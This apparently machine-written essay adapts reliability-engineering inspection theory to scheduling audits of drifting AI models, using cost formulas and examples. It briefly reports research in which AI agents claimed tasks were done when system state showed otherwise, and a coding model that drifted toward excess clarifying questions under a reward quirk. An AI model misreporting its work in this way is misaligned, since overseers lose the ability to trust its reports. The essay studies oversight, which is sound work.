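# Setting audit intervals for drifting AI models with the inspection theory of reliability engineering

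## Inspection intervals and AI models that change

A company usually audits an AI model before putting it into service, where an audit is a planned examination for unwanted behaviour. If the model passes and the company keeps training it on new data, a few weeks later customers are using a version that the auditors never saw. Somebody has to decide when to audit again. A harmful change may run for weeks before anyone finds it if the next audit comes too late, but auditing too often spends most of the money on examining a model that is fine.

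Reliability engineers, who study how equipment fails and what to do about it, have a theory for deciding how often to inspect machines. The inspection interval is the time, or the amount of use, between two planned inspections of the same thing. Their methods for setting it cover both parts that wear slowly and visibly and parts that can break without anyone noticing. An AI model may fail quickly and without anyone noticing, and how much of the theory applies in that case is an open question.

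### From fixed overhaul ages to reliability-centred maintenance

According to Zwingelstein's *Nowlan and Heap's reliability-based maintenance method* (2015), the US Department of Commerce and other flight safety agencies began to require inspections and overhauls at fixed intervals around the 1930s. The US aviation regulator's *Maintenance Control by Reliability Methods* (FAA, 1978) states that the early airline programmes were based on the belief that every functional part of an aircraft needed periodic disassembly. Airlines took the entire aircraft apart at set times, overhauled it and reassembled it, a practice known in the trade as "hard time".

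As aircraft grew more complex, airlines realized that many parts did not need this treatment. They added "on-condition" maintenance, in which a mechanic looks at, measures or tests a part without dismantling it and decides whether it can stay in service. The regulator still approved each of these periods individually, which its own circular calls "awkward and burdensome". So the FAA and the airlines developed a different form of control, in which an airline tracked how often things failed, aimed to keep the rate below a set value, and spent less effort predicting when each part would wear out.

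The tracking showed that some components benefited from neither overhauls nor checks. Airlines scheduled no inspections for these components and only watched their failure record. They called this "condition monitoring", which misleads modern readers because it suggests sensors on a machine. One unit could fall under several approaches. For example, the stabilizer control package of the Boeing 747 came under condition monitoring, but mechanics still checked it for leaks.

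In 1974 the US Department of Defense commissioned United Airlines (AVweb, *The Savvy Aviator #47*) to "describe and justify" how airlines developed their maintenance programmes (*Reliability‐Centred Maintenance (RCM)*, 1981). The department wanted a guide that it could apply to many types of military equipment. The result was Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)* (1978), the founding text of the field. Reliability-centered maintenance aims to secure the safety and reliability that a design is capable of, at the lowest cost.

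Nowlan and Heap's best-known finding is that a maintenance policy based only on a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate, whatever the age limit. WBDG, a US guide to building design and upkeep, quotes this conclusion. The old overhaul rule assumed that parts wear out with age, so more frequent overhauls should prevent more failures. But most parts outside the aircraft's structure did not fail mainly from old age. The problem then became which tasks, if any, to apply to each item, and how often, since a scheduled task that does not reduce failures only adds to maintenance costs.

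### Evident failures, hidden failures and warning signs

Choosing a task starts with defining failure. A functional failure is the point at which a thing no longer does what its user requires. NAVAIR's *Guidelines for the Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance Process* (2005), a US Navy manual in the same tradition, describes it as the inability to perform a specific function "within specified limits", so someone has to write down those limits. This is routine for a fuel pump but much less so for an AI assistant. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, nobody can say whether it has failed until someone decides what rate is acceptable.

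A potential failure is a detectable condition showing that a functional failure is on its way, such as loose turbine blades in a jet engine. The engine may still deliver its thrust, and the pilots may notice nothing, but a mechanic who finds the looseness can take the engine out of service before the damage spreads. The warning interval, which engineers call the P-F interval, is the time from the first detectable sign to the functional failure.

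Functions also differ in whether anyone would notice their loss. An engine's thrust is an evident function because the crew would know if it stopped. A fire detector's function is hidden. On a normal flight, with no fire, a working detector and a dead one are both silent, so the crew can't tell which they have.

NAVAIR defines a hidden failure as one whose effects are not apparent to the crew in normal circumstances *if the failure occurs on its own*. A dead fire detector harms nobody until there is also a fire, and the purpose of checking it is to prevent that combination. A harmful change in an AI assistant can do damage without a second event, from the first conversation onward, and still escape the operator's notice. Some AI failures do resemble the detector's, such as a broken filter that matters only when someone makes a dangerous request. The two kinds of failure need different calculations,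 because harm from the first builds up daily, while harm from the second depends on how often the second event occurs.

### Three tasks that need different facts

Nowlan and Heap found essentially four tasks that a maintenance schedule can give a mechanic. Two of them, reworking an item and discarding it before it passes a maximum age, follow the same logic, so they can be counted as one kind, which leaves three.

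Replacing or overhauling a part at a fixed age makes sense only if the part becomes more likely to fail with age. If failures occur at random, regardless of age, a new part is no safer than the old one. The AI counterpart would be to retire a model, or retrain it from a trusted starting point, after a set number of weeks, whether or not anyone had found a problem.

Inspecting for warning signs requires a detectable sign that comes before the breakdown, called a potential failure, and enough time between the two to find the sign and act. NAVAIR includes both continuous and periodic checks in this kind of inspection. For an AI model, inspectors would look for a measurable shift that comes before the harmful behaviour.

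A failure-finding test, such as a mechanic's test of the fire detector, checks whether a hidden function has already failed. It works without any warning sign, but it only limits how long a failure lasts and does not prevent the first one. Many AI audits are probably of this type, even when the people who commission them consider them preventive. For example, an audit that tests whether the model now helps with fraud can detect the fault only after it has developed.

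### How a model's weights change

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them slightly in whatever direction improves the output on the training data. Engineers do not write the individual weights, and people can tell very little about a model's behaviour by reading them, so they mostly have to run the model to learn what it does.

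An update is any change to the weights of a deployed model, including outright replacement. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Continual learning is training on new data as it arrives while trying to preserve the model's existing abilities. Preserving them is difficult because the same weights affect many behaviours, so adjusting them for one can disrupt another.

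In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied this in models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, using data on 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn from new data for each new configuration, which risked making them worse on products still in production, an effect researchers call forgetting. Retraining on all the data each time was often infeasible because the machines generate too much sensor data to keep. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning. Companies that freeze a model's weights after an audit would give up gains of this size, so they have a good reason to keep changing their models.

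Drift is change over time in how a model behaves or how well it performs. Updates to the model or changes in its environment can cause it, so even an unchanged model can need a new audit. Even if Bosch had not updated its models, for example, new products would still have given them data unlike their training data.

Developers periodically save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. If an update turns out badly, the operator can roll the deployed model back to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the earlier weights exactly, whereas a mechanic cannot return a turbine blade to the condition it was in last month. Rollback does not undo harm already done, and it helps only if someone knows which checkpoint was sound.

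Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. The company gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people using the current version and converts their reactions into reward signals, which are scores for good and bad behaviour. It then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and deploys the new version if a set of tests shows no significant loss of ability. At full pace that is almost five versions a day, so even weekly audits would be about 34 versions apart.

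### Failing while the answers look normal

Those tests before release are a kind of inspection, but a fault can build up across many versions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Training therefore pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wanted some of these questions, since users' instructions can be ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, nothing ever pushed the model back towards editing, and without intervention the share of edits would have dropped steeply. Jackson and colleagues report that they caught the shift through monitoring and changed the reward.

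A user who received one of these questions would have had little reason to object to it. The problem was how often the questions came, which can be seen only by counting across many conversations. The case is also mildly encouraging because the drift was gradual and measurable, and the company was watching the right number.

In other cases the answer itself is false. *Agents of Chaos* describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting, sometimes adversarially, with AI agents, which are models that can operate software as well as write text. In several of the paper's eleven cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task while the state of the computer system contradicted the report. These cases are not evidence about drift, but they show why reading a model's messages is a poor way to check on it. When ordinary software breaks, it often crashes or returns an error. A language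 model with a serious fault can go on producing fluent, polite text at the usual speed, and fluency is most of what an operator sees in normal work. A silent failure of an AI model is one that its operator does not notice in normal work, whether the failure does harm from the first day or only after a second event.

### An assistant that changes every night

As an invented example, suppose an operator updates an assistant's weights every night, and on average one update in 200 introduces a harmful change. The harm stays hidden until an audit finds it, and the operator then rolls the model back. Each audit costs $20,000, and each day of undetected harm costs $10,000.

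They already rule out some schedules. An audit every day would cost $20,000 a day, twice the daily harm from a permanently broken assistant. Without audits, the chance of at least one harmful change within a year is about 84%, and after such a change the operator loses $10,000 a day indefinitely. Auditing every 30 days costs about $667 a day. A harmful change that arrives at a random point in those 30 days lasts about 15 days on average and costs around $150,000.

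These sums leave out the learning that can be lost after a failed audit. The last version the operator knows to be sound is the one that passed the previous audit. Going back to it can discard up to 30 nights of useful learning, unless the operator pays for more audits to find the night when the harmful change occurred.

Even the simple version makes assumptions that engineers can often defend for machines but that may not hold for AI models. It assumes that the failure rate, the chance of failing in the next short period given survival so far, is the same every night. Composer gives a reason to doubt this, because Cursor changed the reward used to train it, and such a change could make the next fault more or less likely. The example also assumes that delay in finding a fault does harm at a known, constant rate, but real harm might be trivial for a month and then enormous in one afternoon.

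Catching trouble early also requires some warning before the failure. Composer's falling edit rate provided one, but the hypothetical assistant goes from sound to harmful in a single night, so its operator can only look for failures that have already happened. The calculations above also assume that an audit finds every harmful change, but a real audit could miss behaviour that appears only in response to requests the auditors never tried.

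The operator of the assistant would struggle to estimate the "one in 200" rate from its own records. An airline can estimate a failure rate from many engines of the same type, but the operator has only one model. Even if a million users talk to it at once, they count as one unit for this purpose, because they all depend on the same weights and would all meet the same fault at the same time. At the illustrative rate, a year of records would contain about two harmful changes, even if the audits caught them all, and that is too few to tell a rate of one in 200 from one in 100.

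## Failure rates and the clock they run on

To set an audit schedule from a failure rate of one harmful change in 200 nights, an operator also needs to know whether the rate rises or falls as the model ages, and must decide how to measure that age. Airlines have good data on how failure rates change with age. They can also measure an engine's age with its hour meter, but a model has no equivalent.

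### Constant, rising and falling rates

Reliability engineers write R(t) for the chance that an item still works at time t. They write f(t) for the density of failures, so that f(t) multiplied by a very short period is the chance that a new item will last until t and then fail within that period. The failure rate h(t) divides one by the other:

h(t) = f(t) / R(t)

Dividing by R(t) gives the failure rate among units that have survived to time t. Few people die at 105 because few reach that age, but the death rate among those who do is very high.

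In the simplest case the rate is a constant, λ. The chance of surviving to time t is then R(t) = e^(−λt), the exponential distribution, and the average life is 1/λ. When the rate is constant, an item's age doesn't affect its chance of surviving any further period. At 1 in 200 per night, the invented assistant has an 86% chance of getting through the next 30 nights without a harmful change, whether it is new or has just gone a year without one.

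For rates that change with age, engineers often use the Weibull distribution, whose failure rate is

h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1)

Here η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The failure rate rises with age if β is above 1, falls if β is below 1, and stays constant if β equals 1. Suppose three assistants all last 200 nights on average before their first harmful change. Someone who knew only that average would audit all three alike, but their risks differ over time. The first has a constant rate. The second has β = 0.5, so its nightly risk falls from about 1 in 89 on night 20 to 1 in 283 on night 200. The third has β = 3, so its risk rises from about 1 in 9,400 on night 20 to 1 in 94 on night 200. The second assistant's operator should therefore audit mostly at the start, while the third's could reasonably wait a while.

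### Six patterns of ageing

While United Airlines was extending its overhaul times, its analysts plotted curves of this kind to find out whether older equipment failed more often. Nowlan and Heap sorted the results into six patterns, and Reliable's trade guide *The Six Failure Patterns* explains each one.

| Pattern | Failure rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and steady, then climbing steeply (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
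| B | Steady or slowly rising, then climbing steeply; typical of piston aircraft engines | 2% |
| C | Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age; typical of turbine engines | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant at all ages | 14% |
| F | High at first, then constant or very slowly rising; typical of electronics | 68% |

The last three patterns have no wear-out zone, and together they cover 89% of the items. These percentages describe one airline's equipment. Later studies in Sweden and the US Navy found different percentages, but according to WBDG, random failures made up 77 to 92% of the total across all three studies.

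Replacing pattern E items at a fixed age is pointless because they fail at random. With pattern F it does harm, since the new unit goes through the risky early period again. This is why scheduled overhauls often raised the failure rate of complex equipment that had been running steadily. Fixed ages still suit parts that corrode, erode or suffer metal fatigue, provided the parts last for reasonably similar times, but often they don't. WBDG reproduces a test in which engineers ran thirty identical ball bearings until they broke, and their lives varied so widely that no replacement age would have worked well.

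Inspection is useful even when failures occur at a constant rate, because a mechanic responds to a part's condition rather than its age. A crack is as visible in a two-month-old blade as in a ten-year-old one. More frequent checks shorten the time a fault goes undetected.

A nightly update looks more like an overhaul than a night of wear, because the operator takes a working system, changes its insides and puts it back into service. If AI models behave at all like pattern F equipment, every update could bring back some early-life risk, and the operator would never reach the period of lower risk that follows.

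### Bathtub curves for AI

Several researchers have proposed applying these tools directly to AI. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, recommend the bathtub curve, failure rates and the mean time between failures, which is the average working time from one failure to the next. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, gives an example of each phase of the bathtub curve. It illustrates early failure with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting offensive messages in 2016; random failure with the Uber self-driving car that struck a pedestrian in 2018; and wear-out with recommendation systems that narrow what people see.

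These are illustrations, and nobody has counted failures by age to see whether the curve fits. The bathtub curve was rare even at United Airlines. The Uber example is also an odd choice for a random failure, because the post explains that the developers had not trained the system for jaywalking. The fault was there from the start and was exposed when the system encountered a jaywalker. The post later concedes that AI risks may form several "partly overlapped" bathtubs, in which case an operator can't use the curve to decide when to audit.

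The mean time between failures is also hard to measure in practice. Mishra and colleagues sensibly count periods of incorrect or malicious output as downtime, but they demonstrate their framework on system status data from providers such as OpenAI. A status page lists the problems the company knows about. If a model gave harmful answers for a month without the company noticing, the page would show a month of uninterrupted service, which would raise the average.

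Mishra and colleagues' description of AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems is more useful. Engineers usually assume that a repair leaves a machine between its old condition and a new one, whereas a new model version is meant to beat the one before. Mishra and colleagues add that each release also brings potential vulnerabilities. The failure rate can therefore rise or fall suddenly at a release, so failures have to be recorded by version.

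### What makes a model older

Fixed weights do not wear, but a model's quality can still decline over time, which researchers have called ageing. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) defined a model's age as the time since it was last trained on current data. They trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, then tested each model on progressively later data. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset.

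Those models were small numerical predictors built before chatbots, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about today's models. The more lasting result is that a model's age in days did not determine its decline. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of good performance, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout.

With language models, researchers turned their attention to changes made by the provider. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones dropped from 84% to 51%. Researchers have since found that behavior also changes under model names that are supposed to refer to a fixed version.

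Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, came closest to measuring a rate. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a single letter to 189 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities meant that something had changed. For six of the hosting companies, their counts total 36 changes in about 31 endpoint-years, or a little more than one per endpoint per year, and the rates for individual companies ranged from 0.8 to 2.2. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and most changes were presumably harmless.

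In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tracked model configurations using the identifier that OpenAI attaches to its answers. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they found no name stable enough to tie an audit to, even among the dated versions that customers choose because they should not change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) states that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". In that study, a hosted model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials in June and in all trials under the configuration recovered in August. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that two ChatGPT models, accessed through the same interface, changed dramatically between mid-August and early October.

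A model can "age" because the world changes around it, because its owner trains it further, or because its owner changes the system that serves it. Aircraft engineers face a milder version of this problem. They choose a measure of age based on what causes the damage: flying hours for an engine, landings for the landing gear, and calendar months for corrosion.

Calendar time is a suitable clock for drift caused by changes in the world, because new slang, new facts and new ways to misuse a model arrive whether or not anyone trains it. For the operator of the nightly assistant, the number of updates is probably a better clock. If each update has a probability p of causing harm and there are u updates a day, the daily rate of harmful updates is about u × p. With one update a night and an illustrative p of 1/200, the first harmful update arrives after 200 days on average. With the same p and Cursor's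 fastest pace of one version every five hours, it would arrive after about 42 days.

Counting updates treats small and large updates alike, which suggests counting the amount of training instead. The choice matters when deciding whether to merge updates. If the risk comes from releasing a version, for example with a faulty configuration, then merging seven nightly updates into one weekly update cuts the risk by a factor of seven. If the risk grows with the training itself, merging them leaves the risk unchanged and only reduces how often the model can be inspected.

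The amount of training may also be the wrong measure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful, from none to all. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful behaviour grew with that share. Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, looked normal until the share reached 90%, but its behaviour also shifted steadily when its reasoning was switched off. Training on correct advice had a far smaller effect. A clock based on these results would have to measure what is in the data, which an operator whose model learns from live users does not fully know in advance. Updates are easy to count, so they seem the best default for an operator who controls the training, with a calendar limit added to account for changes in the outside world.

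### The same name a year later

Customers who rent a model from another company cannot count its updates, so they tend to schedule audits by the calendar. New York City law also uses a calendar interval. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and each audit counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tests whether an audit result lasts that long.

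In the test, a model acting for a fictional investment fund read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied, which gave 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, or 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025, on six in September 2026, and again five weeks later on six models with six different pitches. In total, the audits made 248,400 calls over 13 months to models from five providers.

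After a year, only one of the original four models, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name. Given the same prompts, it showed a different pattern of biases. Founders from elite universities got €16,950 more on average than others in 2025, and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China shrank by 60%, and the penalty for Britain by 79%. A repeat run five weeks later showed no further detectable change.

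Taken together, the nine measured effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect's change was significant under the stricter test, which treats each of the 36 founder names as one observation and corrects for the number of comparisons. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 answers, so Facchini cannot say whether OpenAI had changed the weights or only the way it served them.

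The preference for elite universities persisted in every run, including those on replacement models, but it changed in size and sometimes in form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap was 33 points in funding decisions but only about €9,000 in amounts. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. For DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, however, the old and new models were also a year apart, so the comparison mixes the change of model with the passage of time. Across the six pitches, the preference held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch.

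Facchini also read the providers' documents and found that the promised notice before a model is withdrawn ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months for the models in the study but gave three. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same, and the notice periods were in documentation that the provider could edit at any time. Facchini concludes that changes to the model, rather than a fixed date, should trigger a new audit.

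Three dates are too few to estimate a failure rate. A shift in bias is also not necessarily a failure, and Facchini does not claim that the preference for elite universities is unfair. Still, the study makes a yearly audit hard to defend for rented models, because over that year three of the four audited models were no longer available and the fourth no longer matched its earlier results.

### Six hundred clean nights

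The operator of the nightly assistant is better placed because it knows when every update happens, but it still has to estimate how risky an update is. If the chance of a harmful change is p per night, the probability of n nights without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

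The operator therefore needs about 600 clean nights, or 20 months, to show that the rate is below 1 in 200. If a harmful change always stays in the weights until someone removes it, and audits never miss one, then 20 monthly audits are enough to confirm that every night was clean. At the illustrative $20,000 each, they cost $400,000. If later training can erase a fault that has already hurt people, the operator has to check every night's version separately, which costs $12 million.

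Even an assistant with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, five times better than required, has only a 55% chance of completing 600 clean nights, because the result also depends on luck. A single harmful change raises the number of nights needed to about 950.

Failures *within* one version are easier to measure. To show that a fixed model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in a million, testers need about three million conversations that resemble real use and contain no such advice. They can run these in parallel, whereas a model goes through only one night of training at a time. An operator could train several copies each night to collect more data, but a flaw in the shared data or reward would probably affect every copy, so one night with ten copies would provide much less evidence than ten independent nights.

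### The limits of proof by testing

Aviation faced this problem decades ago with much stricter targets, commonly one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. By the rule of three, proving that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could never establish such rates for software. They also rejected the idea of having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote, because multiplying the versions' failure rates together is valid only if they fail independently, which testing could not establish either. Facchini's results give a reason to take this objection seriously for AI, since models from five competing companies all favoured the same founders.

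Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If someone starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees no failures for t hours, they should put the chance of another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After 200 nights without failure, the chance of 200 more is therefore only 50%, and the chance of 30 more is 87%.

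One reply is that engineers are rarely so ignorant. Bayesian reliability researchers, including Littlewood and Strigini, later developed methods that use a modest prior belief and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose an engineer has good reason to believe there is a 50% chance that a program has no faults. After 200 clean nights, the chance of another 200 is then at least 83%, however bad the program might be if it is faulty. This works well for a program that stays the same. For the nightly assistant, the engineer would instead have to believe there is a 50% chance that the training process *cannot* produce a harmful change, and few engineers would believe that after Composer's reward quirk.

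In aviation, such beliefs rest on knowledge of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements, although the methods are fairly elementary, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. They attribute the accidents to mistakes in the requirements. But verification depends on understanding what the system does in every circumstance, which they consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. An AI operator therefore has to rely more on testing than an aircraft maker does. A rate of 1 in 200 nights is a far less demanding target than one in a billion hours, and ordinary statistics can establish it if the model lasts long enough.

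### From one model to the next

Providers will withdraw many models before a 600-night record is complete, or soon after. In Facchini's sample, Gemini 2.0 Flash was available for about 480 days. The dated version of GPT-4.1 will reach 640 days if OpenAI shuts it down on the announced date. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and was redirecting requests for it to a newer model eight weeks later.

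The operator could try to count the old model's record as evidence about the new one. In Bayesian terms, if the old model's 400 clean nights count in full, only 200 more are needed. If each old night counts for half, the operator needs 400 more. There is little evidence for giving the old nights a high weight. Kaplan reviews experiments in which researchers gave the same harmful fine-tuning to different models and got different results. Training on insecure code made some models misaligned on unrelated questions but left the Qwen 2.5 models relatively unaffected. Training on bad medical advice did affect a Qwen 2.5 model, so resistance varied with the training data even within one model family.

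More capable models also get new kinds of work, such as operating software or spending money. The old model never did these tasks, so its nights without failures are no evidence about them. A better model may well have a lower failure rate, but the operator would be assuming this when they have the least data.

An operator with no transferable record from other models has only the current model's history. A year of that history contains about two harmful changes, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one every 50 days to one every 1,500 days.

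## The least costly checking schedule for silent failures

An operator who trusts its estimate of the failure rate still has to turn it into audit dates. *Optimum Checking Procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963) shows how to balance the cost of checking a machine against the cost of leaving a failure undetected, and much of the later work on inspection timing starts from its model.

### The 1963 model

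*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives a compact account of the problem. A machine starts work at time 0 and fails at a random time, but nobody notices until the next check. Each check costs c, and each day between the failure and its discovery costs k. Checks take no time, do no damage and never miss a failure. Costs are counted up to and including the check that finds the failure.

Call the check times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, with t₀ = 0. If the machine fails at time t, between check n and check n + 1, its owner pays for n + 1 checks and for tₙ₊₁ − t days of undetected failure. Averaging over all the times at which the machine might fail gives the expected cost:

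C = Σ ∫ [c(n + 1) + k(tₙ₊₁ − t)] f(t) dt

Each integral runs from tₙ to tₙ₊₁, the sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and f(t) is the density of failures.

To find the best times, suppose the owner postpones check n by a moment. If the machine has failed since the previous check, the failure lasts a little longer and costs more. But if the machine was going to fail in that very moment, the postponed check catches a failure that would have lasted until check n + 1, and the owner also saves the price of that extra check. In the best schedule the expected loss and the expected saving are equal, which gives

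tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = [F(tₙ) − F(tₙ₋₁)] / f(tₙ) − c/k

where F(t) is the chance that the machine has failed by time t. Once the owner has chosen the first check, this formula fixes all the others.

The algorithm finds the time of the first check by trial and error. The owner starts with the time when the expected cost of undetected failure equals the cost of one check, then computes the later times from the formula. The owner moves the first check earlier if the gaps between checks start to grow, or later if a gap turns negative, and recomputes the schedule.

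In Kaio and Osaki's worked example, a machine lasts 200 time units on average, taken here as days, and its failure rate rises with age. A check costs 20, and each day of undetected failure costs 1. The best first check is on about day 123. By then the chance of a failure is 0.348 and the failure density is 0.0036 a day, so the next gap is 0.348/0.0036 − 20, or about 77 days. The following gaps shorten to 70, 67 and 65 days as the failure rate rises.

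The trial and error is sensitive to the time of the first check. Kaio and Osaki list a second schedule whose first check comes only 75 minutes later, and by the 14th check the two schedules are 64 days apart. This hardly affects the cost, because the machine has almost certainly failed long before then, but it makes the algorithm awkward to run. The algorithm also requires a failure rate that does not fall with age, which rules out equipment with a high early risk of failure, the most common pattern at United Airlines.

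### The square-root rule

When the failure rate is a constant r, the machine's age doesn't affect its chance of failing, so checks should be evenly spaced. In *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance*, Adachi and Nishida (1983) note that even spacing is best only in this case. They also show that preventive maintenance is pointless when the failure rate is constant.

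Let T be the interval. If failures are rare, one that occurs is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, so it goes undetected for T/2 on average, as the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains. Checks cost c/T a day. Failures arrive at a rate of r a day and each costs kT/2, so

cost per day = c/T + krT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the slope, −c/T² + kr/2, to zero gives

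T = √(2c/(kr))

and a lowest cost of √(2ckr) a day. At this interval the owner spends exactly as much on checks as it loses to undetected failures.

For the nightly assistant, the illustrative figures are $20,000 for c, $10,000 for k and 1/200 for r. The best interval is √800, or about 28 days, and it costs $1,414 a day, split equally between audits and harm. The exact 1963 calculation gives 27.6 days, so the approximation is very close here. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

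| Change to the example | Best interval | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 days | $1,414 |
| An audit costs $5,000 | 14 days | $707 |
| An audit costs $80,000 | 57 days | $2,828 |
| Undetected harm costs $1,000 a day | 89 days | $447 |
| Undetected harm costs $100,000 a day | 9 days | $4,472 |
| One harmful change in 50 nights | 14 days | $2,828 |
| One harmful change in 1,500 nights | 77 days | $516 |
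| A new version every five hours, with the same risk per version | 13 days | $3,098 |

Because of the square root, the cost of an audit has to fall to a quarter before auditing twice as often is worthwhile. Nightly audits would be worthwhile only if each cost a few tens of dollars, which might be possible with an automated set of tests but not with a team of human experts.

Auditing at twice or half the frequency given by the rule raises the total cost by only 25%. An operator who rounds a 28-day interval up to 30 days loses about $2 a day.

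This matters for AI models because a year's record leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. For the nightly assistant, the range was thirtyfold, from one in 50 nights to one in 1,500, but the best interval varies only from 14 to 77 days. An operator who picked 33 days would spend 38% more than necessary at either extreme, and less than that at any rate in between. The price of harm is probably even harder to estimate than the failure rate, but it is under the same square root, so a tenfold error in it changes the interval by a factor of about three.

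The model assumes that only a check can reveal a failure, but in practice users complain or a journalist writes a story. Sengupta's *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* (1980) covers the case where symptoms appear some random time after the failure, unless an inspection finds it first. If faults in the nightly assistant showed symptoms after 30 days on average (with a constant chance each day), the best audit interval would lengthen to about 45 days. If they showed symptoms within 20 days on average, scheduled audits would never be worth running. An operator should therefore find out how quickly complaints reach the people who can act on them before spending much on audits. Users may never complain about faults they cannot see, such as Composer's excess of clarifying questions.

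### Failure rates that change with age

For rates that rise or fall, Keller found a way round the trial and error in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974). He replaced the list of check times with a smooth density n(t), the number of checks per day at time t. Kaio and Osaki's version of his result, where h(t) is the failure rate at age t, is

n(t) = √(k h(t)/(2c))

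This applies the square-root rule separately at each age, since the local interval between checks is 1/n(t). The first check comes when the area under n(t) reaches 1, the second when it reaches 2, and so on.

The method also works for falling rates. The two assistants with changing risks from the discussion of the Weibull distribution both last 200 nights on average before their first harmful change. The method schedules audits on nights 13, 32, 55, 80 and 108 for the assistant whose risk falls with age, and on nights 88, 124, 152, 176 and 197 for the one whose risk rises. An operator who knew only the average would audit both every 28 nights, which would start too late for the first assistant and waste three audits on the second before night 88.

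Kaio and Osaki compared three of the shortcuts with the exact schedule for their 200-day machine. The exact schedule had an expected cost of 95.11. Nakagawa and Yasui's method, which works backwards from a late check, gave 95.13. Munford and Shahani's, which makes the chance of failure the same in every interval, gave 95.39, and Kaio and Osaki's own refinement of Keller's density gave 95.54. The highest of these is less than half a percent above the optimum, and Kaio and Osaki sensibly recommend whichever method is convenient.

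An operator who ignores the rising rate and checks every 89 days, as the square-root rule suggests for this machine, has an expected cost of about 99.7, which is 5% above the optimum. Since little is known about whether AI failure rates rise or fall, an operator could reasonably start with evenly spaced checks and shorten the interval only after a change that plausibly raises the risk, such as a new reward.

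Models are eventually withdrawn, but the formulas above assume they run indefinitely. *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon* (Viscolani, 1991) shows that Keller's problem usually has no best schedule if it is simply cut off at a fixed date. The truncated formula includes the price of a check only if a failure follows before the cut-off, so late checks add almost nothing to the calculated cost and their number grows without limit. Viscolani's remedy is to cap the number of checks. An operator who pays for every audit, whether or not a failure follows, can simply compare the price of a late audit with its expected saving. If the provider will withdraw the nightly assistant in s days, an audit 28 days after the last one has about a 14% chance of finding a fault, and finding one would save $10,000 × s. The expected saving exceeds the audit's $20,000 price only if s is more than 14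 days, so the operator can skip an audit due in the last two weeks.

### Harm that accelerates

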